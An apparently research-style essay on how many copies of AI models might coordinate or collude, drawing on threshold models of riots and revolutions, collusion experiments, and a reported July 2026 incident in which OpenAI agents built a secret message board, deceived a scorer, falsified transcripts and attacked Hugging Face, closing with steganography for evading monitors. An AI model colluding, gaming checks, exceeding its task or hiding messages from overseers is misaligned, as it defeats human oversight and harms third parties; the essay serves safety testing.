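Testing one copy of a model, even repeatedly, measures only what that copy does alone, but some outcomes depend on how many copies act together. Suppose a company runs a service on 1,000 copies of a model. If 299 copies stop working, customers get slower replies, but if 300 stop, the service fails. Whether the failure comes with any warning depends on how the copies' choices are related.

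*Coordination* means that agents choose actions that fit together. Most coordination is useful, as when several copies divide a programming job so that no two edit the same file. *Collusion* is coordination among AI agents against the interests or instructions of those they work for. For example, two copies collude if one hides a fault in its work and the other, assigned to check it, knowingly lets the fault through.

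### When joining pays only if others join

The simplest model of such a choice is the *assurance game*. Two copies each decide whether to join in a joint action or carry on with their assigned work. The payoffs measure how well each outcome serves whatever goal the copy pursues, with the first copy's payoff given first:

| | Second copy joins | Second copy works |
|---|---|---|
| First copy joins | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
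| First copy works | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both copies joining is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own choice, and so is both copies working. Which one occurs depends on what each copy expects the other to do. If a copy puts the chance that the other will join at *q*, joining is worth 4*q* on average and working is worth 3, so the copy should join only when *q* is above 75%. Two copies that both estimate *q* at 70% will keep working, and an observer could not distinguish them from copies that would never join.

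In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough to make players cooperate, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the assurance game, players will cooperate if they trust each other to do the same, so one believable message could move both copies from working to joining without any change in their skills or goals.

### Copies that decide independently

Suppose first that each of the 1,000 copies stops work with the same probability, whatever the others do. If that probability is 27%, an average of 270 copies stop, and the chance that at least 300 do is about 2%. If it is 33%, the average is 330 and the chance is about 98%. A small rise in each copy's probability changes the outcome this much because the share of a large group that takes part stays close to the average.

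This jump would surprise only someone who monitored the service as a whole and not the individual copies. When each copy had a 27% chance of stopping work, about 270 copies were already stopping, and a tester who ran a single copy 100 times would have seen it stop about 27 times. Such a test gives warning while the chance is between about 3% and about 30%, a range that takes almost two generations of models to cross if the odds of stopping rise four-fold with each generation.

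The margin is much smaller if a small share of the copies could cause the harm. If the company ran 100,000 copies and 300 could still do the damage, it would be enough for each copy to join 0.3% of the time, and a 100-trial test would have a 74% chance of finding nothing. The group can also cross the threshold because the company runs more copies, even if the model stays the same. If each copy joins 1% of the time, the chance that at least 300 join is about 0.1% with 25,000 copies and more than 99% with 35,000. Single-copy tests work well if the copies act independently, but developers have to base the number of trials on how many copies they will run and how few could cause harm.

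### Copies that join when others do

People deciding whether to strike or riot usually look at what others are doing. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described each person by a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

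Granovetter then replaced the person with threshold 1 with someone with threshold 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. A developer could make a similar mistake after an incident. If retraining raised the threshold of one copy that others depended on, the group might pass its next test even though almost every copy was as ready to join as before.

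In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group with thresholds of *x* or less. If a share *r* is taking part now, *F*(*r*) will take part at the next step, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. A group can have several stopping points. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, this was also the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models at about the same time.

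A jump does not require the unusual set of thresholds in the first example. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2.

Testing copies in isolation would be almost useless for predicting this leap. With a standard deviation of 12, about 1.9% of the copies would act even if no others did, and participation would stop at about 4%. With a standard deviation of 13, about 2.7% would act alone, and nearly all the others would eventually join. In 1,000 single-copy trials, testers would expect about 19 copies to act in the first case and 27 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

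Tests of whole groups are better, but one test in which nothing happens proves little. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 formed at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0% to 99% was equally common. About 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% would contain one person willing to start and nobody willing to follow, so about half of all crowds would end with at most one rioter. In a set of ten crowds, all ten would end that way only about once in 800 sets, so repeating the test is well worthwhile.

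The outcome also depends on who can see whom. In Granovetter's example, a person will join a crowd of 100 once participation reaches 50%, and 48 people have joined. If this person counts friends double, and 15 of 20 friends in the crowd have joined, participation appears to be 52.5%, so the person joins. When Granovetter and his colleagues added such friendships to simulations of the first crowd, usually only one person rioted instead of 100. A test in which every copy can see every other may therefore give a different result from a deployment in which each copy sees only a few.

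### Chance and the missing first mover

These models assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, allowed for mistakes. In their simulations, a person became more likely to join as participation approached the threshold, but could join too early, fail to join or drop out. A small amount of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found, so the outcome depended less on whether one particular threshold was missing. Macy and Evtushenko had expected the randomness to make groups harder to predict.

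Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone would join after one other person but nobody will go first. If members always follow this rule, the group never acts. If they occasionally make mistakes, someone eventually starts by accident and the rest join. Macy and Evtushenko found that the effects of chance grew with the size of the group. This is encouraging for forecasting a group's behaviour from the average willingness of its members, but it also means that the lack of a first mover can't be relied on to keep the group from acting.

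Suppose each copy in such a group has a one-in-1,000 chance of moving first by mistake. In a test with 10 copies, the chance that any of them starts is about 1%, so the test could miss the behaviour. In a deployment of 10,000 copies, at least one will almost certainly start, and the rest will follow if they can see it.

### Why the revolutions of 1989 were a surprise

The fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised both those who led it and those who lost power. In *Now out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran (1991) attributed this to the gap between what people wanted and what they said in public. East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including one another, about the chances of a successful uprising. The governments looked invincible, but opposition was ready to grow explosively once enough people lost their fear of speaking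 out.

Kuran had set out the theory two years earlier in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), using the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions as examples. In his model, people gain from publicly supporting whichever side looks stronger, but hiding their real views causes them psychological discomfort. Those who dislike the government most feel the most discomfort, so they are the first to switch to the opposition as it grows. Each switch makes the opposition look stronger, which encourages more people to switch.

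In an example from Kuran, a revolution becomes easier to start while public opposition stays at zero, so someone who measured only public opposition would see no change. At first, no rumour about the opposition's strength could start a revolution. After private discontent has grown, people would have to believe that more than 50% of the population, weighted by influence, supported the opposition, and support would then climb to 80%. If supporting the opposition also becomes more rewarding, a belief that more than 20% support it is enough to bring in everyone.

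In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position to be very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran thinks the French and Iranian revolutions began largely because repression loosened, which made opposition safer. Less monitoring could have the same effect on copies of a model.

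Kuran's evidence has a weakness that follows from his own theory. Much of what he reports about hidden discontent in Iran comes from accounts given after the revolution, when people had good reason to exaggerate their earlier opposition. Some may have turned against the Shah late and then claimed to have wanted him gone all along. The theory explains well how a revolution could come as a surprise, but it is harder to show how willing people were to join one beforehand.

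### Telling a copy that others have joined

In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Kuran remarked that such events would be easy to foresee if people's preferences were "written on their foreheads". Granovetter likewise warned that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. He describes an attempt by Dozier (1977), who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and predicted the outcome in the other five. The threshold model predicted worse than ordinary statistical methods when it explained less than half of the variation in individual thresholds, and much better when it explained more. Granovetter advised caution because some of the data used for the predictions may have been recorded after the women had made their choices.

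Unlike sociologists, AI testers can start a copy from the same state many times and change only what it learns about the others. If they tell it that none have joined, then that 10% have, then 20%, and so on, they can measure *F* directly and calculate where the group would end up.

To see how much warning this could give, suppose that the thresholds of a model's copies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and that the average threshold falls from one generation to the next:

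| Average threshold | Copies that join if they think nobody else has | Copies that join if they think half have | Final participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | almost none | 20% | almost none |
| 40% | 0.04% | 80% | almost none |
| 20% | 5% | 99% | nearly all |

A hundred trials with isolated copies would probably detect nothing until the third generation, by which time the whole group would act. A test that led copies to believe others were taking part would give a clear warning in the first generation. Conditional participation can therefore have a gradual precursor, but only if testers create that belief.

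This test cannot show exactly when the leap will happen, because its result is nearly the same just before the leap and just after it. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, 97% or 98% of copies would join in both cases after learning that half the others had. The test also works only if the copy believes the information.

### Copies that decide alike

People can act together without influencing one another. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which everyone in a street opens an umbrella at the same time because it has started to rain. Copies of a model have far more in common than people in a street. They have the same weights, so the same situation will tend to produce the same response in all of them.

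If the copies were identical, they would in effect make one decision. With a willingness of 27%, the chance that at least 300 of 1,000 copies stop work would be 27%, compared with 2% for independent copies. At 33%, it would be 33% instead of 98%. Similarity makes joint action less likely when willingness is high but much more likely when it is low. If a model would stop work in only 1% of situations, independent copies would practically never reach 300, while identical copies would all stop together 1% of the time.

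Even a slight correlation between copies' choices can make large-scale coordination much more likely. If each of 1,000 copies has a 20% chance of joining and they choose independently, the chance that at least 300 join is less than one in a trillion. If the correlation between any two copies' choices is just 0.01, the chance rises to about 1%. A developer that assumes independence because copies usually behave differently could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

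Testers can learn what 1,000 identical copies would do by running one copy in many different situations. Repeating the same situation 1,000 times would teach them little more. A small set of situations may leave out the unusual one that makes the model act. When that situation arises in deployment, many copies may act at once, without an early stage in which only a few do.

Testers face the hardest case when the copies are alike and each will join only if enough others do. Suppose that every copy would join once 5% of the others had, but none would go first. Tests of single copies would find no problem, but once 5% had joined for any reason, all the others would follow. Granovetter objected to modelling crowds as a two-player game because this works only if everyone has the same preferences. Copies of one model come much closer to this than people do, so the assurance game may describe them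 better than it describes a crowd.

Joint action could also begin without a first mover. A copy that knows the other player is a copy of itself has reason to expect both to make the same choice. Its estimate of *q* could then pass 75% without the copies exchanging any messages. Testers can check for this by telling the model in some trials that it is dealing with its own copies and in others that it is dealing with a different model.

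### Agreeing without communicating

Copies that are willing to act together may still have to agree on what to do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Players who chose at random would match 1% of the time, but people do much better because they often pick 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such choices *focal points*, meaning choices that parties who cannot communicate each expect the others to make because they stand out.

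Researchers measure this kind of agreement with the *coordination index*, which is the chance that two randomly chosen players made the same choice. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). If six of ten players choose one option, three choose another and one chooses a third, the index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90, or 40%. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 when players choose at random.

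The index measures agreement between pairs of copies, so it can hide differences in group size. If 1,000 copies split evenly between two options, the index is about 50%. If 700 choose the same option and the other 300 each choose a different one, it is about 49%. An action that needs 600 participants would fail in the first case and succeed in the second. Testers should therefore also record the size of the largest group that chooses the same option.

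Copies may also have a high index either because they are anticipating one another or because they have the same habits. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed more because their answers varied less. In earlier experiments on people, Bardsley and colleagues (2010) asked some participants just to pick an answer and others to try to match a partner. Giving copies the same two instructions is one way to separate the explanations. If the copies agree equally often under both, shared habits are probably enough to explain the agreement. If they agree more when they are trying to match, they are probably taking the other player into account.

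The distinction affects which precautions would help. Blocking messages between copies stops neither kind of agreement. Giving copies different instructions, or using different models, may break up shared habits, but it may not help if one option stands out to all of them. When nothing stands out, the copies need a convention, which they would have to learn in training or establish through some channel that testers could look for.

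## What has been observed when many AI agents can coordinate

Aharon and colleagues used two of the instructions from Bardsley's experiments, telling more than 20 language models to pick any answer or to try to match a partner. They asked each multiple-choice question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. On a question with five options, the normalised coordination index is 1 when players agree as often as they would by chance and 5 when they always agree.

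| Players and questions | Told to pick | Told to match a partner |
|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| Llama models, Amsterdam | 2.02 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models, Amsterdam | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, Nottingham | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models, Nottingham | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The models agreed nearly as often without being asked to. Trying to match raised people's scores by 0.73 and 0.98 but the models' by only 0.15 to 0.29, so most of the models' agreement probably came from shared habits. On a question offering champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people's index rose from 1.46 to 4.33 when they tried to match, because most of them chose money. The models' index fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.71.

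Each figure for models in the table comes from a single family. When the researchers combined models from three families, people clearly outscored the mix on the Nottingham questions. More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then took the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match a partner whose list may be in a different order. Copies that all saw the same list would agree more often, so these tests may understate how alike copies would act in deployment. The wording of the question also mattered. The Qwen models' matching score rose from 1.92 to 2.80 when the researchers asked them to answer as someone from Amsterdam would.

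Aharon and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-oss in a bargaining game against recorded human choices. Two players see discs of different values on a board, and each decides, without communicating, which player should get each disc. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Both versions of the model earned 28.5 points on average, but their human partners earned 18.8 with the 20-billion-parameter version and 32.0 with the 120-billion-parameter version. A test that recorded only the model's own score would not have shown this improvement. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the improvement was gradual.

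Shared habits can cause trouble even when no agent intends any. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited bandwidth flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent behaving this way would probably have done little damage.

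Agents can also develop new conventions together. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from groups of 24 to 200. Each agent chose a name from a list, gained points if its partner chose the same one, and remembered only its own recent rounds. The groups settled on a single name without central direction, and could strongly favour one name even when agents tested alone had no preference. A large enough minority that always used a different name could overturn the convention, but the size needed depended on the model and the names involved.

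### Accepting an offer to collude

Agreeing on a name is harmless, but other researchers have tested whether models will cooperate against other players. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) put agents in groups of four to play a bluffing game or compete for a shared resource. They offered an agent either a private channel to a partner or private hints for the pair, and stated that this was unfair to the others. Either tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

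Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The four smallest, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accepted all 500 offers of each tool, so willingness to collude did not grow with model size among these models.

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Qwen accepted the private line 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the private line 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutral offers. Accepting a neutral offer is weaker evidence of collusion, because a private line to a colleague is normal in many kinds of work. Still, testers who had tried only the first wording would have overestimated how reliably these models refuse.

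An individual agent's willingness to collude was also a poor guide to what the group did. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it formed an alliance only 3% of the time because it nearly always chose Claude as its partner, and Claude always refused. If a more willing model had replaced Claude, GPT-4.1 could have colluded regularly without any change in its own behaviour.

Anthropic found that agents could also start colluding without an offer. In its pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it, because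 a price war may also lead sellers to charge the same. A price that stayed well above cost would be stronger evidence.

### Finding a partner

An agent that wants to collude may not know who else is willing. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Who Else Is In?*, placed three, five or seven agents on a public channel to discuss an ordinary engineering project. Two of them had a secret role, but neither knew who the other was, or even whether there was another. They succeeded if each privately named the other within 15 rounds. The researchers ran 30 trials for each model and group size, first without any advice on how to find a partner and then with some:

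| Model | Advice | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Random guessing | – | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Claude failed in all 90 trials without advice but succeeded in 78% of trials with it. The 90 failures were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its true success rate without advice was below about 3%, but they indicated almost nothing about what it could do with advice.

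The agents' private notes help explain this. Claude often held back because it might be detected, and GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other agent to reveal itself. Like some of the groups in the threshold models, these pairs lacked a first mover, and a little advice was often enough to get one agent to move first.

Kaushik and colleagues assigned the secret roles, so their results concern what models can do rather than what they tend to do. They also tested AI monitors on the public messages. Even when the monitors were strict enough to flag 5% of innocent agents, they caught only 17% to 45% of the pairs that Gemini formed without advice.

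### Teamwork across model generations

Harmful coordination requires many of the same skills as useful teamwork, and developers can test teamwork openly. Anthropic tested five models from different generations by having groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were all bad, but the agents worked together in very different ways. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

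How gradual this progress looks depends on the measure. The share of accepted changes had improved greatly by Opus 4.8, but successful work on shared files appeared only with Sonnet 5. A tester who tracked only accepted changes might have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking, while one who tracked only work on shared files would have had little warning.

Testing agents one at a time can miss large differences in how well they work in groups. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it ran on. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of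 the other models. Because those weaker groups sometimes succeeded, testing them would have given some warning.

Better coordination can also make agents less harmful. When Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another. Mythos 5 copies reached a truce in 98% of 120 trials, although some locked the others out first. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement.

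A group may also achieve more just because it does more work. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search for security flaws in open-source software while sharing a forum. The agents with the forum found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but they used about four times as much text and searched a wider area. In the area both groups searched, they found flaws at about the same rate relative to the text they used. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the forum seems to have changed where the agents looked more than how efficiently they worked.

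### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated on a much larger scale than in any of these experiments, and against the company's intentions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' main message board.

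OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken through the intended flaw, so many agents could not complete their tasks honestly.

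Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and noticed signs of other agents in a software repository they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

The agents soon organised themselves. About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task and a larger budget took over much of the founder's work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this one. The agents developed shared rules for claiming a job or asking others to stop, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

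Most of the agents' work aimed to deceive the automatic scorer. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers. Instead, they looked for ways to make their answers appear legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked.

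Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help the others. Several volunteered for experiments that, if they went wrong, would probably make the volunteers' own tasks impossible to finish. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them to take part. Some of the volunteers' runs crashed or ended early, but the experiments added useful information to the board. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to take such risks. The investigators concluded that the group reached several goals that one agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time.

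On 11 July, after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. During this period, 533 agents were active on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack overall. Early the next day, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

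The rise from 20% to over 90% looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, but the agents might have joined regardless of how many others did, because the discovery made the attack more useful to all of them at the same time. There is some evidence that agents were influenced by others joining. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) quotes an agent that recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task but decided to continue, partly because its task was impossible and partly because of "peers doing it".

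The figure of over 90% also covers only agents that had found the board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were 6% of them, and many of those 1,200 had gone looking for a way to cheat. An agent chosen at random would therefore have been much less likely to join.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search the records, and they warn that these search agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The attackers had also falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The main counts are more reliable than the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did.

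### Whether there were precursors

The agents had been coordinating for two months before the attack. In a conference talk that SC Media reported in August, two OpenAI staff traced the behaviour to early May. Agents stuck on their tasks tried to reach the internet, and one found a way to leave files where others could read them. This grew into a message board where agents running different models and working on different tasks asked for help. By late May, they had reached the internet and posted the method for others to use. In June, OpenAI began testing the highly persistent model, and the behaviour escalated.

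OpenAI seems to have noticed what the agents were doing only after an outage. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that the first message went undetected at the time and that an outage in early July led the company to discover the activity. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' heavy use overloaded the repository and caused the outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. Agents had already gained full control of the repository on 26 June.

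On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which erased the old board. The new round of tests began on the evening of 7 July, and within 20 hours some agents were communicating again. The founder of the main board did not know that another group of agents had set up a board about five hours earlier. The investigators' dates come from the agents' own records, so they are more reliable than Eastland's article, which says the message board returned weeks after the shutdown.

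So the attack did have precursors, some of them serious, but it is harder to say whether they were gradual. The behaviour grew from requests for help to a joint attack on another company within about ten weeks, and it grew faster after a more persistent model arrived. Nobody was measuring it, so there is no record of how many agents took part at each stage or how this varied between models. Although the episode is therefore poor evidence that large-scale coordination appears without warning, it strongly suggests that developers can miss the warning, because tests that score each agent on its own task are not designed to show what agents do together.

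Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that OpenAI will respond partly by using new training environments to teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. This should help if agents joined because they mistook requests on the message board for instructions. It may help less if they joined because they expected to benefit, and it would not necessarily stop the first agent from asking for help.

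### How large a step it was

Cotra, giving a personal view after the investigation, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last clear one. The best-known cases of cheating from six months earlier involved single agents that edited tests or found files of answers. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. Another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running within the company, and Cotra expected agents to be capable of this within about six months. Cotra also pointed out that the agents in the incident had made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool a scorer.

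This is a reasonable worry about where the trend leads, but "halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over a company. The jump also looks larger to outsiders, who had seen single agents cheat and then learned of 1,200 agents working together. OpenAI's own records contained the stages in between, which makes the change look less sudden.

Sceptics can attribute much of the incident to the unusual conditions. OpenAI gave many agents impossible tasks, let them share a repository not designed to keep them apart, and ran some for days. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from others as part of the job. On this view, the agents were trying very hard to pass a test, and messages and deception helped them do it. They also misunderstood how the test worked,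 which suggests that the group did not clearly grasp its situation.

These points help explain the incident, but they make it only partly less worrying. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and they helped other agents that had different tasks. Developers will make mistakes again, and future agents may have other goals that they can't reach honestly. The two readings differ most on what would happen under better conditions. OpenAI could test this by running a similar number of agents on tasks that are all possible and checking whether they still set up a board and use it to cheat.

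### Testing groups

Most experiments on collusion have used three to eight agents. Anthropic's software projects used up to 80 agents and the naming game of Ashery and colleagues up to 200, but both involved harmless coordination. None came close to the 1,200 agents that used the July board, or to the tens of thousands they were drawn from.

Behaviour that starts only when a rare agent goes first can easily fail to appear in groups this small. Nobody knows how rare such agents were in July, because agents that found an existing board had no need to start one.

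Testers can avoid this problem by making it appear to a single agent that others have already joined, for instance by giving it a recorded message board. If its chance of joining were near the 90% seen at the height of the attack, ten trials would almost certainly reveal the behaviour. Testers could also vary how many agents appear to be taking part, while keeping the useful information the same, to find out whether agents respond to the number of participants or only to the chance of success. This would be much cheaper than running a thousand agents, although a capable model might detect that the board was a recording.

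Testers need live groups to learn what a group could achieve, because nobody on a recorded board responds to the agent's contributions. OpenAI already has teams of models try to contact agents from which they should be isolated, but this tests whether they can do so when asked. The agents in July made contact without being asked, so developers also need to give groups ordinary work, including some tasks that cannot be finished honestly, and examine the messages between agents as well as their scores.

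## Hidden messages that need a shared convention

The agents that shared a message board in July 2026 made little effort to hide from people, so investigators could later read what they had written. Reading messages is much less useful if agents use *steganography*, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that nobody notices it is there. An encrypted message is unreadable but obviously secret, whereas a steganographic one might look like a remark about the weather.

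Two agents can exchange hidden messages only if they share a *convention*, a rule that specifies which features of the text carry the message and what those features mean. Without one, they will fail to communicate however skilled they are, so a test of the pair may show no progress until they acquire one.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two accomplices in widely separated cells who want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through the warden's messengers. The warden reads everything and delivers only what looks innocent. He allows the exchange because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forged or altered message. The prisoners therefore need to communicate secretly through messages the warden reads, and to check that each message really comes from the other.

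Christian Cachin later proposed a measure of how well such prisoners hide their messages. If an innocent writer produces text *x* with probability *P*(*x*), and a writer hiding a message produces it with probability *Q*(*x*), the measure is the relative entropy, the sum of *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over all possible texts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

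Suppose an innocent prisoner opens half their letters with "Dear" and half with "Hello", while a prisoner with a secret uses "Dear" 60% of the time. The measure is about 0.03 bits per letter, so the warden learns almost nothing from a single letter. Over 100 independent letters, it adds up to 2.9 bits. A warden who accused anyone who used "Dear" at least 59 times would catch about 62% of the guilty prisoners and wrongly accuse about 4% of the innocent ones. If the prisoners' method kept the greetings and everything else in their normal proportions, the measure would be zero. In a dissertation on steganography, Filler calls such a system perfectly secure, because no algorithm can tell the two kinds of text apart.

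The measure is hard to apply to language models. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the warden has to know what innocent text looks like. This requirement is circular for the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because testers could collect innocent examples only if they already knew which examples contained hidden messages. Normal reasoning also differs between models, so a baseline from one may not suit another. Strange wording is also an unreliable sign of a hidden message, since harmless accidents of training can cause it and a well-hidden message can look normal.

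Even with a good baseline, Cachin's measure describes only the text, so it has the same value whether the intended reader understands the message perfectly or not at all.

### Skill without agreement

A hidden channel carries no message unless the sender can write the signal, the receiver can read it, and both agree on what it means.

Suppose a sender has four signals for four meanings, which can be matched in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If the sender and the receiver each pick one of these matchings at random for every message, the receiver will be right 25% of the time, the same as by guessing. This is true even if both use their chosen matchings without error, so their results would not reveal their skill.

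Suppose each party does its job correctly with probability *s*, and any mistake turns the receiver's answer into a random guess. If the two share a matching, they succeed with probability 25% + 75% × *s*². If only one of them can make mistakes, the probability is 25% + 75% × *s*.

| Skill of each party | One party with a perfect partner, shared matching | Both parties, shared matching | Both parties, random matchings |
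|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| 40% | 55% | 37% | 25% |
| 60% | 70% | 52% | 25% |
| 80% | 85% | 73% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Testers who watch only pairs without a convention see a 25% success rate in every generation of models. When two fully skilled agents then acquire a shared matching, their success rate rises to 100%, although neither has become more capable. But testers who supply the matching themselves can see the skills develop gradually, most clearly by testing each role separately.

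If each party keeps to its first choice, pairs still score 25% on average, but the receiver is wrong every time in 9 of the 24 possible combinations and right every time in one. A score far below chance therefore also takes skill. Testers could notice this by looking at each pair separately, but an average over all pairs would hide it.

### Where a convention can come from

In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) find that agreeing on a hidden scheme is now harder for AI agents than building one. The likelihood of secret communication may therefore depend less on how skilled models are than on how easily they can agree on a scheme.

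Agents could agree without any contact by using focal points. If a model chose the same one of the 24 matchings 60% of the time and spread its other choices evenly, two of its copies would choose the same matching about 37% of the time, compared with 4% if they chose at random. This predictability also helps overseers, because a developer has copies of the model too and can ask them which matching they would choose.

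Overseers have less information to go on when agents are trained together. When developers reward several agents as a team, many conventions may earn the same reward. Any convention that both sides follow is a Nash equilibrium, a point Denamganaï takes from the philosopher David Lewis in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026). Which convention the agents settle on can depend on chance details, such as the random numbers used to start training. Schroeder de Witt argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) that an outsider who cannot rerun the training generally cannot predict which convention will result.

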